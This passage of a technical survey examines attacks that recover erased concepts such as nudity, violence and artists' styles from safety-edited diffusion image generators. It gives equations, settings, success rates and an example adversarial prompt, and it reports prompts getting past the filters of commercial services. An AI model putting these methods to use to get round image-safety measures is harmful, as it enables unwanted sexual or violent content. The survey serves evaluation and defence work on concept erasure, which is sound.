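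SubAttack builds each new word from a weighted combination of real ones, so the weights also give some idea of what the new word contains. For an ESD model with garbage trucks erased, the words with the largest weights included "dumpster", "bin" and "landfill". For churches, they included "kirk", the Scots word for a church. These lists are only partial, since it took 547 vocabulary entries to account for 90% of the squared weight in the first church embedding.

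Chen and colleagues then tried blocking the directions they had found. After they removed 100 directions from an ESD model with nudity erased, the success rate of concept inversion fell only from 85.1% to 75.7%. They had to remove 390 directions, about half of the 768 available, to lower it to 8.9%, and image quality had declined sharply long before that.

### Erasure as input filtering

These results are the main support for the input-filtering hypothesis, which Pham and colleagues state in terms of probability. Let $x$ be a picture of the concept and $y$ the input to the model. They believe that current methods reduce $P_\theta(x \mid y)$, the probability of such a picture given the input, only when $y$ is the concept's name or a similar input. A more robust method would reduce $P_\theta(x)$, the probability over all inputs, but nobody can calculate this for a large model. Even a low $P_\theta(x)$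 would be a limited guarantee, because an attacker can pick a rare input that still produces the concept.

"Filtering" here describes how an erased model behaves. The model has no separate filter that someone could find and switch off. In the earlier preprint, Pham and colleagues described erasure as "merely remapping the concept in token space". In the conference version, they claim more carefully that "some degree of input filtering is occurring", which fits the incomplete recovery of objects better. As further evidence, they point out that words learned on erased models also work in the original model.

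In the task-vector paper, Pham and colleagues checked the idea on a model small enough to search systematically. They trained it to generate handwritten digits from a "prompt" of eight numbers, then fine-tuned a copy to draw other digits when asked for a zero. They tested the copy on every prompt in which each number took one of five values, 390,625 in all. Some of these prompts still produced a zero with very high probability.

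They edited another copy without using any prompt. They fine-tuned the model to draw only zeros, recorded the change in its weights (the task vector), and subtracted that change from the original model. Searching the same grid was then much less successful at bringing the zero back, as the hypothesis predicts, because an edit that doesn't depend on a particular input can't work by filtering one.

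On Stable Diffusion, task vectors resisted concept inversion far better than the other methods. With the learned word, average accuracy on the ten erased objects was 0.2% for task vectors and 60.1% for ESD. Achieving this requires strong edits, which can damage unrelated concepts.

A low score under concept inversion, such as this 0.2%, can mean that the search failed even though the model can still draw the concept. Prompting the same edited models with the objects' names gave 10.8%. For churches, the name gave 12.4% and the learned word 0.4%, so the search had missed an embedding that was already in the vocabulary.

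A failed concept inversion attack can also mean that the edit has damaged the whole model. In the few cases where the attack failed in the original experiments, Pham and colleagues found that the erased models could also produce poor pictures for unrelated prompts. Some later methods face the same trade-off between resisting attacks and preserving image quality. According to *SuMa* (2025), STEREO resists concept inversion but loses image quality, while RACE, another method built to resist attacks, remains vulnerable. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that its method, S-GRACE, resists several other attacks but not concept inversion.

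## Searching for real prompt words with the model's own denoiser

An embedding found by concept inversion is useful only to someone who can feed it directly into the text encoder. Anyone can type a prompt made of real tokens, but such a prompt is harder to find because the search must end on tokens in the vocabulary. An attacker with the erased model's weights can still use the denoiser's error to guide that search.

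### Why tokens are harder than embeddings

Concept inversion can move in small steps because a slightly shifted embedding is still a valid input. A search over real tokens has to jump between separate points, and the gradient at one token doesn't reliably predict the loss at a distant one. Trying every combination is also infeasible, since CLIP's vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens allows more than 100 trillion three-token sequences.

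One shortcut is to learn free embeddings first and swap each for its nearest real token at the end. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work on language models in which this final swap badly damaged the result. Swapping after every step can instead stall the search. If the steps are short and the tokens far apart, each embedding returns to the token it came from.

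PEZ, the method that Wen and colleagues propose, avoids this by keeping a free copy of the prompt alongside the real one:

1. Replace each embedding in the free copy with the nearest embedding in the vocabulary. This is the projection step, and it gives a real prompt.
2. Compute the loss and its gradient for the real prompt.
3. Apply that gradient to the free copy.
4. Repeat, and project one last time at the end.

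Small steps therefore add up in the free copy until an embedding is closest to a different token. Wen and colleagues took the idea from the training of networks with binary weights, where rounding can also erase small updates. Since the loss can rise when a token changes, it helps to keep the best prompt found so far, as *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) did over 3,000 steps.

### P4D: matching the original model

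Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting4Debugging*, applied this search to erased models and called their attack P4D. It starts from a prompt that produces the concept in the original model but not in the erased one. The original model generates a picture from that prompt, and the program compresses the picture into a latent and adds noise. Both models then predict the noise, the original with the old prompt and the erased model with a candidate prompt. The loss is the squared distance between their predictions:

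$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c', t)\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\theta^*$ and $\theta$ are the weights of the original and erased models, $c$ is the encoded old prompt and $c'$ the encoded candidate. If the two predictions agree at every noise level, the erased model should generate much the same picture as the original.

The candidate exists in two copies, as in PEZ. With $P_{\text{free}}$ for the free embeddings and $P_{\text{real}}$ for their projection onto the vocabulary, the update is

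$$P_{\text{free}} \leftarrow P_{\text{free}} - \gamma\,\nabla_{P_{\text{real}}}\mathcal{L}$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size, 0.1 in their experiments. The search runs for 3,000 steps. Every 50 steps the program generates a picture from the current prompt, and it keeps the prompt whose picture most resembles the original model's.

P4D has two variants. P4D-N discards the old prompt and builds a new one from N random tokens, with N set to 16. P4D-K keeps the old prompt, which makes the result easier to read, and inserts a learnable token after every K tokens, with K set to 3.

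Chin and colleagues first generated three pictures per prompt and kept only the prompts that produced the concept in the original model and never in the protected one. They counted an attack as successful if any of three new pictures contained the concept. The success rate without an attack is therefore zero by construction, so these figures are closer to the share of blocked prompts that the attack unblocked than to an ordinary attack success rate.

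| Protected model and prompts | Number of prompts | Random tokens inserted | P4D-N | P4D-K | Either variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, nudity | 361 | 14.1% | 50.7% | 47.2% | 66.6% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (strong), nudity | 112 | 23.1% | 34.0% | 37.8% | 55.3% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (maximum), nudity | 204 | 22.9% | 25.7% | 38.7% | 52.7% |
| Negative prompt, nudity | 209 | 18.2% | 25.4% | 20.4% | 41.0% |
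| Safe Latent Diffusion (maximum), all of I2P | 1,667 | 18.9% | 22.1% | 25.5% | 40.9% |
| ESD, French horns | 200 | 18.9% | 62.6% | 29.5% | 72.7% |

The random baseline inserts tokens in the same places as P4D-K but doesn't search for them. Searching tripled the success rate on nudity against ESD but added only two percentage points against a negative prompt.

Using both variants raised every score, partly because each prompt then had two chances. No single prompt length was best, but pooling P4D-N's results with 8, 16 and 32 tokens similarly raised its nudity score on ESD to 77.9%. In the ESD nudity test, people who checked the flagged pictures judged 6.7% of P4D-N's hits to be false alarms, compared with 31% of the hits from 16 purely random tokens.

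Chin and colleagues' comparison with free embeddings is less convincing. They optimised these embeddings without projecting them, and reached only 27.7% on ESD with the K layout. A free search can use every real prompt as well as the embeddings in between, so its lower score must come from how they ran it. Beerens, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, optimised the text encoder's whole output freely and recovered nudity from an ESD model in 98% of cases, against 49% without an attack. Projection produces a prompt that can be typed, but there is no good reason to think it makes the attack stronger.

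### When the defence obstructs the search

Safe Latent Diffusion and negative prompts act during sampling, so a tester can switch them off. Chin and colleagues ran the search with the protection off, then switched it back on to test the prompts.

| Protection | P4D-N, on during search | P4D-N, off during search | P4D-K, on during search | P4D-K, off during search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion (maximum) | 25.7% | 41.0% | 38.7% | 39.1% |
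| Safe Latent Diffusion (strong) | 34.0% | 50.3% | 37.8% | 42.8% |
| Negative prompt | 25.4% | 27.9% | 20.4% | 32.5% |

All six scores went up, some by a lot. This seems odd, because the search no longer had any information about the defence it had to beat. Chin and colleagues suggest that the protection narrows the range of prompts the search can explore. They call this "information obfuscation", after the "obfuscated gradients" of image-classifier research, where some defences seemed strong only because they spoiled the gradients that attackers relied on.

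With the protection off, the denoiser is the original one, so the search looks for other strings of tokens that act like the old prompt. Some of these strings evidently still work when the protection is turned back on. By contrast, Pham and colleagues found that learned embeddings failed unless the search took the sampler's arithmetic into account. A string of real tokens usually matches the concept's name less closely than a learned embedding does, which may be why more of the strings get past the protection.

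If a search run with the protection on gives a low score, the defence may be strong or the search may have got stuck. Running the search again with the protection off takes little effort and helps to tell which.

### UnlearnDiffAtk: using the erased model as a classifier

Zhang, Jia and colleagues designed UnlearnDiffAtk to work without P4D's second denoiser. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2023) gave them their starting point, a way to classify pictures with an image generator. To decide whether a picture shows a church or a barn, the method adds noise to the picture, runs the denoiser once with each caption, and picks the caption that gives the smaller error.

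The derivation has five steps. Let $d(c)$ stand for the average denoising error on a picture $x$ with prompt $c$:

$$d(c) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

**Bayes' rule.** The probability that caption $c_i$ belongs to picture $x$ is

$$p_\theta(c_i \mid x) = \frac{p(c_i)\,p_\theta(x \mid c_i)}{\sum_j p(c_j)\,p_\theta(x \mid c_j)}$$

where the sum runs over all the candidate captions. If every caption is equally likely beforehand, the $p(c)$ terms cancel.

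**From likelihood to error.** Nobody can calculate $p_\theta(x \mid c)$ exactly for a diffusion model. But training maximises a lower bound on its logarithm, and after some simplification this bound is a constant minus $d(c)$. Putting $\exp[-d(c)]$ in place of the likelihood gives

$$p_\theta(c_i \mid x) \approx \frac{\exp[-d(c_i)]}{\sum_j \exp[-d(c_j)]}$$

**Relative errors.** Dividing top and bottom by the numerator leaves only differences between errors:

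$$p_\theta(c_i \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{\sum_j \exp[d(c_i) - d(c_j)]}$$

Li and colleagues found this form useful because the error varies a lot with the particular noise, while the difference in error between two captions on the same noise varies much less.

**The attack as classification.** Take a target picture of a church and look for the prompt $c'$ that the erased model, used as a classifier, would match to it most confidently. Making the probability as large as possible means making the sum underneath as small as possible:

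$$\min_{c'} \sum_j \exp[d(c') - d(c_j)]$$

This is awkward to use directly because it isn't clear which other captions belong in the sum, and each one requires extra runs of the denoiser. Li and colleagues needed about 1,000 seconds to classify one picture among 1,000 classes.

**The convexity bound.** The exponential function is convex, so its value midway between two points is never more than the average of its values at those points. Applied to $2d(c')$ and $-2d(c_j)$, this gives

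$$\exp[d(c') - d(c_j)] \le \tfrac{1}{2}\exp[2d(c')] + \tfrac{1}{2}\exp[-2d(c_j)]$$

The last term doesn't contain $c'$, so the search can ignore it. The first term shrinks exactly when $d(c')$ does. What remains is

$$\min_{c'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c', t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Zhang, Jia and colleagues show that this bound loses no information when there are only two classes. The same is true for any number of fixed alternatives, because for every caption $c_j$ other than $c'$, $\exp[d(c') - d(c_j)]$ equals $\exp[d(c')]$ times a factor that doesn't involve $c'$. The whole sum is therefore smallest where $d(c')$ is smallest.

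The method minimizes the same loss as concept inversion, but its search has to end on real tokens. The classifier derivation explains why a low denoising error should indicate a good prompt, but it doesn't produce a new objective.

### How the search handles tokens

UnlearnDiffAtk also handles the vocabulary differently from P4D. As *SuMa* describes it, each position in the added text holds a set of weights over the whole vocabulary. The weights are never negative and add up to one, so the position's embedding is a weighted average of real embeddings. The program adjusts the weights after each gradient step to keep them within these conditions, which allow fewer embeddings than concept inversion does. UnlearnDiffAtk then converts the weights to real tokens using the method from *TextGrad* (2022), an attack on language models that draws tokens by sampling.

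The search runs for 40 steps with 50 sampled timesteps. It places five tokens in front of the original prompt for I2P and three for styles and objects. One published prompt against an ESD model adds "rundreamed niece" before "Church with snowy background." The prompt still contains the word "church," and the added tokens undo the edit's effect on it. A simple filter on that word would therefore stop this prompt, though it might miss one that P4D-N built from scratch.

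Dropping the original model saves a run of the denoiser at each step and the memory for a second network. The attacker still needs a target picture. The main experiments used pictures from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, but pictures from other sources can also work. With target pictures from version 2.1, the nudity rate on ESD was 73.9% instead of 76.1%, and the top-three rate for Van Gogh's style was 82% instead of 76%. Zhang, Jia and colleagues also show successful examples that used pictures from the internet.

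### P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk compared

Zhang, Jia and colleagues ran both attacks on the same ESD models, using 142 nudity prompts from I2P and 50 Van Gogh prompts.

| Test on ESD | No attack | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Minutes per prompt, P4D | Minutes per prompt, UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 20.42% | 69.71% | 76.05% | 34.7 | 26.3 |
| Van Gogh, top guess | 2% | 30% | 32% | 50.8 | 38.9 |
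| Van Gogh, top three guesses | 16% | 78% | 76% | 50.8 | 38.9 |

In the nudity test, 29 prompts worked without an attack, 99 with P4D and 108 with UnlearnDiffAtk. Of the 113 prompts that were blocked without an attack, UnlearnDiffAtk made 79 (70%) work and P4D made 70 (62%) work. The style results differ by one prompt in each direction.

UnlearnDiffAtk's advantage in success rate is also uneven in other tests. In nine comparisons covering nudity, violence and illegal activity on three protected models, it scored higher in five, P4D scored higher in three, and they tied in one. Most of the gaps were under two points. Its time saving is more consistent, at about a quarter in both tests here and slightly more for objects.

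The 76.05% rate also comes from the most favourable settings tried. Placing the tokens after the prompt instead of before it lowered the rate to 66.9%. Across seven lengths of added text, the rate ranged from 71.1% to 76.1% with no clear trend. These variations are about as large as the gap between the two attacks.

The results differed much more in another group's run. *ReLAPSe* (Kolton, Marzol and colleagues, 2026) reproduces results from the paper on ZIUM, another prompt attack, in which P4D reached only 29.5% on nudity against ESD, while UnlearnDiffAtk reached 80.2%. The unattacked rate was almost the same, at 21.1%. A weak result for P4D in one paper is therefore poor evidence that a model resists it.

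Researchers also disagree about whether the original model's predictions are a better target than the true noise. Chin and colleagues tested a version of PEZ that used the true-noise loss on the erased model, the same objective as UnlearnDiffAtk's. It succeeded on 26.6% of the nudity prompts that ESD had blocked, about half of P4D's rate. Beerens and colleagues also prefer P4D's loss, arguing that the original model's prediction is more informative even with its flaws. But when they optimised embeddings freely, the two losses did almost equally well on ESD, and both recovered Van Gogh's style in 99.8% of cases. Either target is good enough with that much freedom, so the disagreement probably has more to do with the token search than with the loss.

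### Does the prompt work with other seed noise?

Both attacks find a prompt for a particular picture, and the usual test then generates an image from one fixed seed. A prompt that works only with that seed would be of little use to an outsider who can't choose the seed.

Chin and colleagues retried each successful prompt with ten new seeds. P4D-N's prompts worked with an average of 7.4 of the ten seeds on ESD and more than nine on both settings of Safe Latent Diffusion. By contrast, Beerens and colleagues report that prompts from P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk "almost completely fail" with other seeds.

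The two experiments differ in ways that could explain much of this. Chin and colleagues tested only nudity and counted only prompts that had already succeeded once. Beerens and colleagues counted every prompt and included painting styles and objects. They also gave each attack 64 tokens to optimise, far more than the three to five that UnlearnDiffAtk normally adds, which makes the search harder. Neither loss contains the seed noise, since both use fresh random noise at each step. But some overfitting to the test seed is likely, because the target picture usually comes from that seed and P4D selects its final prompt using pictures generated from it.

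To find prompts that work across seeds, Beerens and colleagues built an attack called RECORD, which doesn't project at all. It changes one token at a time:

1. Pick a position in the prompt and put random tokens there, one after another, averaging the gradients they give.
2. Use this average to score every token in the vocabulary at once, and keep the best 64.
3. Run the denoiser with each of the 64 to get its actual loss.
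4. Accept the best one only if it also lowers the loss on a separate reference set.

RECORD makes twenty passes over the whole prompt, measuring its loss on many pictures of the concept. On an ESD model with Van Gogh erased, its prompts succeeded 64% of the time across seeds, compared with 3.4% for the plain request. Shortening the prompts from 64 tokens to 16 lowered the rate to 26.2%. RECORD did up to 17.8 times as well as the earlier attacks under the same conditions.

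Anyone using P4D or UnlearnDiffAtk can test whether successful prompts still work with other seeds on their own model by generating images from each prompt with about ten new seeds. They should also run the original prompts with those seeds for comparison. Zhang, Jia and colleagues found that changing only the seed produced nudity in 14% of images on ESD, so some successes with new seeds are not due to the attack.

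### Training a language model to generate the prompts

Attacking 142 prompts at 26 minutes each takes more than 60 hours on one graphics card, and the search starts from scratch for each prompt. Kolton and colleagues tried to make the results of this search reusable with ReLAPSe, which trains a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to turn ordinary prompts into adversarial ones.

The training uses reinforcement learning: the program samples outputs from the language model, scores them and makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For each target picture it samples eight prompts. The score of a prompt $y$ is how much it improves the erased model's noise prediction over an empty prompt:

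$$R(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_{t_k}, t_k)\rVert_2^2 - \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_{t_k}, c_y, t_k)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $c_y$ is the encoded prompt and $n$ is the number of sampled timesteps, which is 12 in the experiments. The program subtracts the group's average score from each prompt's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then updates the language model to make above-average prompts more likely.

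If all eight candidates share the same noise and timesteps, the error for the empty prompt is the same for each, so it cancels when the program subtracts the average. In that case, ReLAPSe ranks prompts by the same denoising error that UnlearnDiffAtk minimises. But its search doesn't need to pass gradients through the denoiser or the vocabulary, so it avoids the problem of small steps between distant tokens, and its candidates are mostly fluent text.

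ReLAPSe-S trains on one target picture at a time, for up to 1,000 steps, and stops once a prompt works. ReLAPSe-M trains a single language model on all the targets and can then produce prompts without a new search. The table gives success rates on nudity. Two of the erasure methods in it, SalUn and ScissorHands, choose which weights to change by how much they matter to the concept.

| Erasure method | No attack | UnlearnDiffAtk | ReLAPSe-M | ReLAPSe-S |
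|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 20.4% | 73.2% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 88.0% | 97.9% | 90.9% | 100% |
| UCE | 21.8% | 79.6% | 50.0% | 98.6% |
| AdvUnlearn | 7.7% | 21.8% | 84.5% | 93.7% |
| SalUn | 1.4% | 18.3% | 7.0% | 58.5% |
| ScissorHands | 0% | 6.3% | 4.9% | 62.7% |

ReLAPSe-S recovered Van Gogh's style from ESD in 44% of cases by top guess and 94% by top three guesses, compared with 32% and 76% for UnlearnDiffAtk. It also recovered churches in 96% of cases.

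The AdvUnlearn result matters most for judging defences. UnlearnDiffAtk had little success against AdvUnlearn's text encoder, which was trained to resist attacks, but ReLAPSe broke it nearly every time using the same kind of error signal. UnlearnDiffAtk scored low because its limited token search missed prompts that worked.

ReLAPSe-M, the shared version, did better than UnlearnDiffAtk on ESD and AdvUnlearn but worse on the other four methods in the table. It needs long training beforehand, which Kolton and colleagues name as its main limitation.

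ReLAPSe-S's scores need more caution because it had many more chances to succeed. Kolton and colleagues sample several prompts per case and count a success if any of them works. During training, a single target can go through up to 8,000 candidates, and the run stops at the first one that produces the concept. If the same detector is used to stop the run and to score the attack, its false alarms will accumulate. This is a particular concern for ScissorHands, which Beerens and colleagues report damages image quality more than most methods do.

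Some of the successes may also come from ordinary rewording. One published example turns a short request for a parachute in a forest into a longer description that still contains the word "parachute". Kolton and colleagues' results don't include the language model before training. Giving that model the same number of tries would measure how much of the success comes from the denoiser's feedback and how much from rewording.

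## Building prompts from the text encoder alone

P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk and ReLAPSe all run the erased model's denoiser many times. An attacker without the denoiser's weights can't do that but may still have the model's text encoder, because Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses a public version of CLIP and most erasure methods leave it unchanged.

Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, showed that an attacker can change a picture using only the text encoder. They designed their method, QF-Attack, to remove objects from images. To remove a young man, they took ten sentences ending in "and a young man", deleted those words from a copy of each, and subtracted the copy's embedding from the original's. They kept only the dimensions in which all ten differences had the same sign, then searched for the five-character suffix that most changed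 the prompt's embedding in those dimensions. Their best search method lowered the average similarity between the pictures and the target object from 0.229 to 0.186, while random suffixes lowered it only to 0.223.

### From pairs of prompts to a concept vector

Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable Are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, turned this idea around to put an erased concept back. Their attack, Ring-A-Bell, starts with $N$ pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept. For Van Gogh's style, ChatGPT wrote landscape descriptions, and each pair consisted of one description with "with Van Gogh style" added and the same description without it. The average difference between the embeddings is the concept vector:

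$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(P_i^{c}) - f(P_i^{\neg c})\right]$$

Here $f$ is the text encoder, $P_i^{c}$ is the prompt with the concept, and $P_i^{\neg c}$ is the prompt without it. Averaging cancels much of what is specific to a single prompt.

The program then adds this vector to the embedding of an ordinary prompt $P$:

$$\tilde{e} = f(P) + \eta\,\hat{c}$$

The strength $\eta$ controls how much of the concept goes in (it has nothing to do with the $\eta$ in ESD). The result is a list of numbers that nobody can type, so the last step looks for $K$ real tokens whose embedding comes closest to it:

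$$\hat{P} = \arg\min_{P' \in S^K} \lVert f(P') - \tilde{e}\rVert_2^2$$

where $S$ is the vocabulary. Hsu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm for this. It starts from 200 random prompts, keeps those that score well, combines parts of them, swaps some tokens at random, and repeats this for 3,000 generations.

A toy encoder with two dimensions illustrates how the steps work together. Its first number roughly tracks churches, and its second tracks the setting.

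| With a church | Without a church | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| "a church on a hill" (5, 3) | "a barn on a hill" (1, 2) | (4, 1) |
| "a church in a city" (6, 7) | "a barn in a city" (2, 8) | (4, −1) |

The concept vector is the average difference, (4, 0). If "a quiet village street" has the embedding (1, 5), then adding the vector with $\eta = 1$ gives a target of (5, 5). The search compares candidate strings with this target:

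| Candidate | Embedding | Squared distance, $\eta = 1$ | Squared distance, $\eta = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "village street lamp" | (1, 6) | 17 | 145 |
| "steeple parish lane" | (4, 5) | 1 | 81 |
| "cathedral nave arch" | (6, 1) | 17 | 65 |

With $\eta = 1$, the second string is closest to the target, and it keeps both the church and the village. With $\eta = 3$, the target moves to (13, 5), far from every candidate, and the closest string no longer includes the village. The real encoder produces 77 vectors of 768 numbers for each prompt, but choosing the strength involves the same trade-off.

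### What the attack assumes about the encoder

The text encoder is the only network in these equations, so an attacker can prepare the prompts offline and try them on any number of models. Hsu and colleagues also derived a more general version that uses both denoisers and matches their noise predictions at every timestep. They describe P4D as a special case that samples one timestep at a time. They set the general version aside because it requires the weights of the erased model and a similar original model.

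Because the search leaves out the denoiser, it doesn't test whether a prompt works. The method assumes that the concept is roughly a direction in the encoder's output, so that adding the same vector has a similar effect on different prompts. It also assumes that the erased model still draws the concept when given an embedding near the target, $\tilde{e}$. A tester with the weights can check this by feeding $\tilde{e}$ straight into the denoiser, which helps show whether a prompt failed because of a poor concept vector or a poor token search.

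The attack also assumes that the attacker's encoder matches the one in the erased model. TEA, from Farashah and colleagues, breaks this assumption by editing only the text encoder. It trains the encoder on pairs of prompts with and without the concept until a second network can no longer tell their embeddings apart. An attacker who computed a concept vector with the edited encoder would find little difference between the embeddings to average. With the original encoder, the vector would be intact, but the erased model would embed the resulting prompt differently. However, TEA trains on only a sample of prompts, so it doesn't guarantee the same result for unusual strings of tokens.

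### Results on nudity and violence

Hsu and colleagues took 95 nudity prompts and 250 violence prompts from I2P and generated one picture per prompt with a fixed seed. They used NudeNet to check for four kinds of exposed body part and Q16 to check for violence. For QF-Attack, they chose words about clothing or peacefulness as the ones to suppress.

| Model | Nudity, original prompts | Nudity, QF-Attack | Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | Violence, original prompts | Violence, QF-Attack | Violence, Ring-A-Bell |
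|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.6% | 51.6% | 93.7% | 60.4% | 62.0% | 96.4% |
| ESD | 12.6% | 6.3% | 35.8% | 42.4% | 56.0% | 54.0% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (maximum) | 2.1% | 9.5% | 42.1% | 16.0% | 14.8% | 19.2% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (strong) | 12.6% | 13.7% | 61.1% | 20.8% | 24.2% | 50.0% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (medium) | 30.5% | 28.4% | 91.6% | 34.0% | 32.8% | 76.4% |
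| Negative prompt | 4.2% | 5.3% | 34.7% | 28.0% | 24.8% | 80.0% |
| Ablating Concepts | 59.0% | 56.8% | 89.5% | 62.0% | 58.4% | 97.6% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 37.9% | 37.9% | 68.4% | 50.4% | 53.6% | 79.6% |

Ring-A-Bell beat QF-Attack in every comparison except recovering violent content from ESD. But QF-Attack is a weak baseline, since it adds only five characters to the prompt and its inventors designed it to remove content from images.

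As the first row shows, Ring-A-Bell also raised the original model's nudity rate from 52.6% to 93.7%, so its prompts elicit the concept more strongly than the I2P prompts do, and some of the gain on erased models must come from this. ESD produced nudity 24% as often as the original model did on the original prompts and 38% as often on Ring-A-Bell prompts, which suggests that the attack got around some of the erasure. For violence, the same ratio fell from 70% to 56%, so the higher rate on ESD may be due only to the stronger prompts. The results for Ablating Concepts and Forget-Me-Not provide little evidence either way, because Hsu and colleagues found that neither method had removed these concepts effectively in the first place.

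When an attack counted as successful if any of three settings of $K$ and $\eta$ worked, the success rates on ESD rose to 55.8% for nudity and 86.0% for violence. The original prompts had only one try each.

Hsu and colleagues also ran P4D-N on the nudity prompts, with 16 tokens. Under their own, stricter standard for counting nudity, it reached 21.1% on ESD, compared with Ring-A-Bell's 35.8%. Under P4D's looser standard, the published figures are 66.3% and 55.8%. However, the row labels appear to be swapped, and all five Ring-A-Bell figures under the looser standard are identical to the three-setting results under the stricter one. The comparison under the looser standard is therefore unreliable.

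Hsu and colleagues show examples of successful recovery for cars and Van Gogh's style but give no success rates. Weng and colleagues later measured success rates for objects and found that Ring-A-Bell prompts raised the rate on ESD but not on Receler.

### Prompt length and other settings

A longer prompt can match the target embedding more closely, but it also gives the search more combinations to get through. The best length against ESD was different for the two concepts:

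| Concept | 8 tokens | 16 tokens | 38 tokens | 77 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 14.7% | 35.8% | 29.5% | 20.0% |
| Violence | Not tested | 38.8% | 46.4% | 54.0% |

The search method mattered as much. Replacing the genetic algorithm with PEZ cut the nudity rate from 35.8% to 11.6% on ESD but raised it from 34.7% to 56.8% when the defense was a negative prompt.

The choice of prompt pairs also affects what the vector represents. Twenty pairs about blood gave a 66% violence rate on ESD, while thirty pairs that also covered guns and robbery gave 54%. The blood-only vector scored higher even though it covered less of what people mean by violence. Hsu and colleagues suggest this is because the Q16 detector recognizes blood more easily.

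### Online services

In 2023, Hsu and colleagues also tried their prompts on Midjourney, DALL·E 2, Stable Diffusion XL and Gen-2, which makes both images and videos. The table for these services gives the average number of tokens that had to change before a prompt worked, not success rates.

| Service | Tokens changed, nudity | Tokens changed, violence |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | 44.5 | 35.5 |
| Midjourney | 36.75 | 5.25 |
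| Gen-2 | 33.5 | 4.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 1.33 | 0 |

Midjourney, DALL·E 2 and Gen-2 blocked nearly all the unedited nudity prompts because the genetic search can pick explicit words. The researchers altered those words and sometimes added unrelated description around the prompt. For nudity, the number of changes on these services is more than twice the prompts' 16 tokens, so it presumably includes the added description.

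The edits alone were not enough in the one comparison that Hsu and colleagues show. With both kinds of edit, an original prompt failed in all five attempts on DALL·E 2, and its Ring-A-Bell version succeeded in all five. These services filter prompts and may also filter images, so the results are better evidence about their filters than about concept erasure.

### Gibberish prompts and poor pictures

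The search scores a string only by the distance between embeddings, so it doesn't favour grammatical text. In *Erased but Exploitable*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) ran Ring-A-Bell's prompts through a gibberish detector, which flagged all of them. The prompts' average perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a language model, was 4,736, compared with 505 for the original I2P prompts. The survey by Zhang and colleagues also notes that grammar checkers can catch such prompts.

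However, the same gibberish detector flagged 51% of the original I2P prompts, which real users had written, so a service that blocked everything it flagged would reject many ordinary requests. A perplexity limit might better separate adversarial prompts from user-written ones. Neither filter would stop someone who runs the model on their own computer.

Komaei Koma and colleagues also tested whether the attack produces usable pictures, to compare it with BEAP, their own attack, which uses readable prompts. They used 200 nudity prompts from I2P and 50 prompts for golf balls, and checked the pictures with detectors that BEAP's search had not used. Their stricter measure also required a picture to match the initial prompt and pass a threshold for visual quality. The erasure methods they tested included MACE, which combines closed-form edits with small trained adapters, and SPM, which uses adapters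 alone.

| Concept and method | Detected, no attack | Detected, Ring-A-Bell | All criteria, no attack | All criteria, Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, UCE | 6% | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Nudity, ESD | 46% | 55% | 17% | 0% |
| Nudity, MACE | 12% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Nudity, SPM | 46% | 60% | 15% | 0% |
| Nudity, Receler | 26% | 61% | 9% | 0% |
| Golf balls, UCE | 88% | 94% | 54% | 48% |
| Golf balls, Receler | 0% | 8% | 0% | 2% |

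None of Ring-A-Bell's nudity pictures met all the criteria, but some of its golf ball pictures did. Even the original model passed this stricter measure with only 17% of its pictures on the nudity prompts. The measure also favours BEAP, which uses the same thresholds for prompt match and visual quality to guide its search. Still, Ring-A-Bell's pictures averaged only 0.13 to 0.17 on prompt match, where the threshold was 0.3. They came much closer on visual quality, averaging 0.35 to 0.38 against a threshold of 0.4.

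How much distortion matters depends on the purpose of the test. A distorted image of a golf ball is still evidence that the model can draw golf balls, but it is of little use to someone who wants a particular picture.

Against MACE, Ring-A-Bell did worse than the original prompts. It replaces the whole prompt, so it can lose wording that already worked. A tester should therefore count the original prompts' successes separately.

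### Generators with other text encoders

Newer generators such as Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 also use T5, an encoder trained only on text. In *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025) computed concept vectors for nudity with both CLIP and T5, using the 50 prompt pairs that Hsu and colleagues had released. In CLIP's vocabulary, the five words closest to the vector all concerned nudity or undress. In T5's vocabulary, the five closest were "matter", "taking", "according", "leader" and "discipline".

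Jiang and colleagues attribute this to training. CLIP learned from captioned pictures, so it groups words by how the things they describe look, while T5 learned the meaning of whole sentences. T5's output in Flux is also nearly 18 times as large as CLIP's in Stable Diffusion. Ring-A-Bell could still work despite the word test, because it searches for a whole string of tokens and no single word has to match the vector.

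Their attack results on Flux.1 [dev] were mixed. EraseAnything is the ESD-like method designed for this kind of model.

| Model | Nudity, no attack | Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | Violence, no attack | Violence, Ring-A-Bell |
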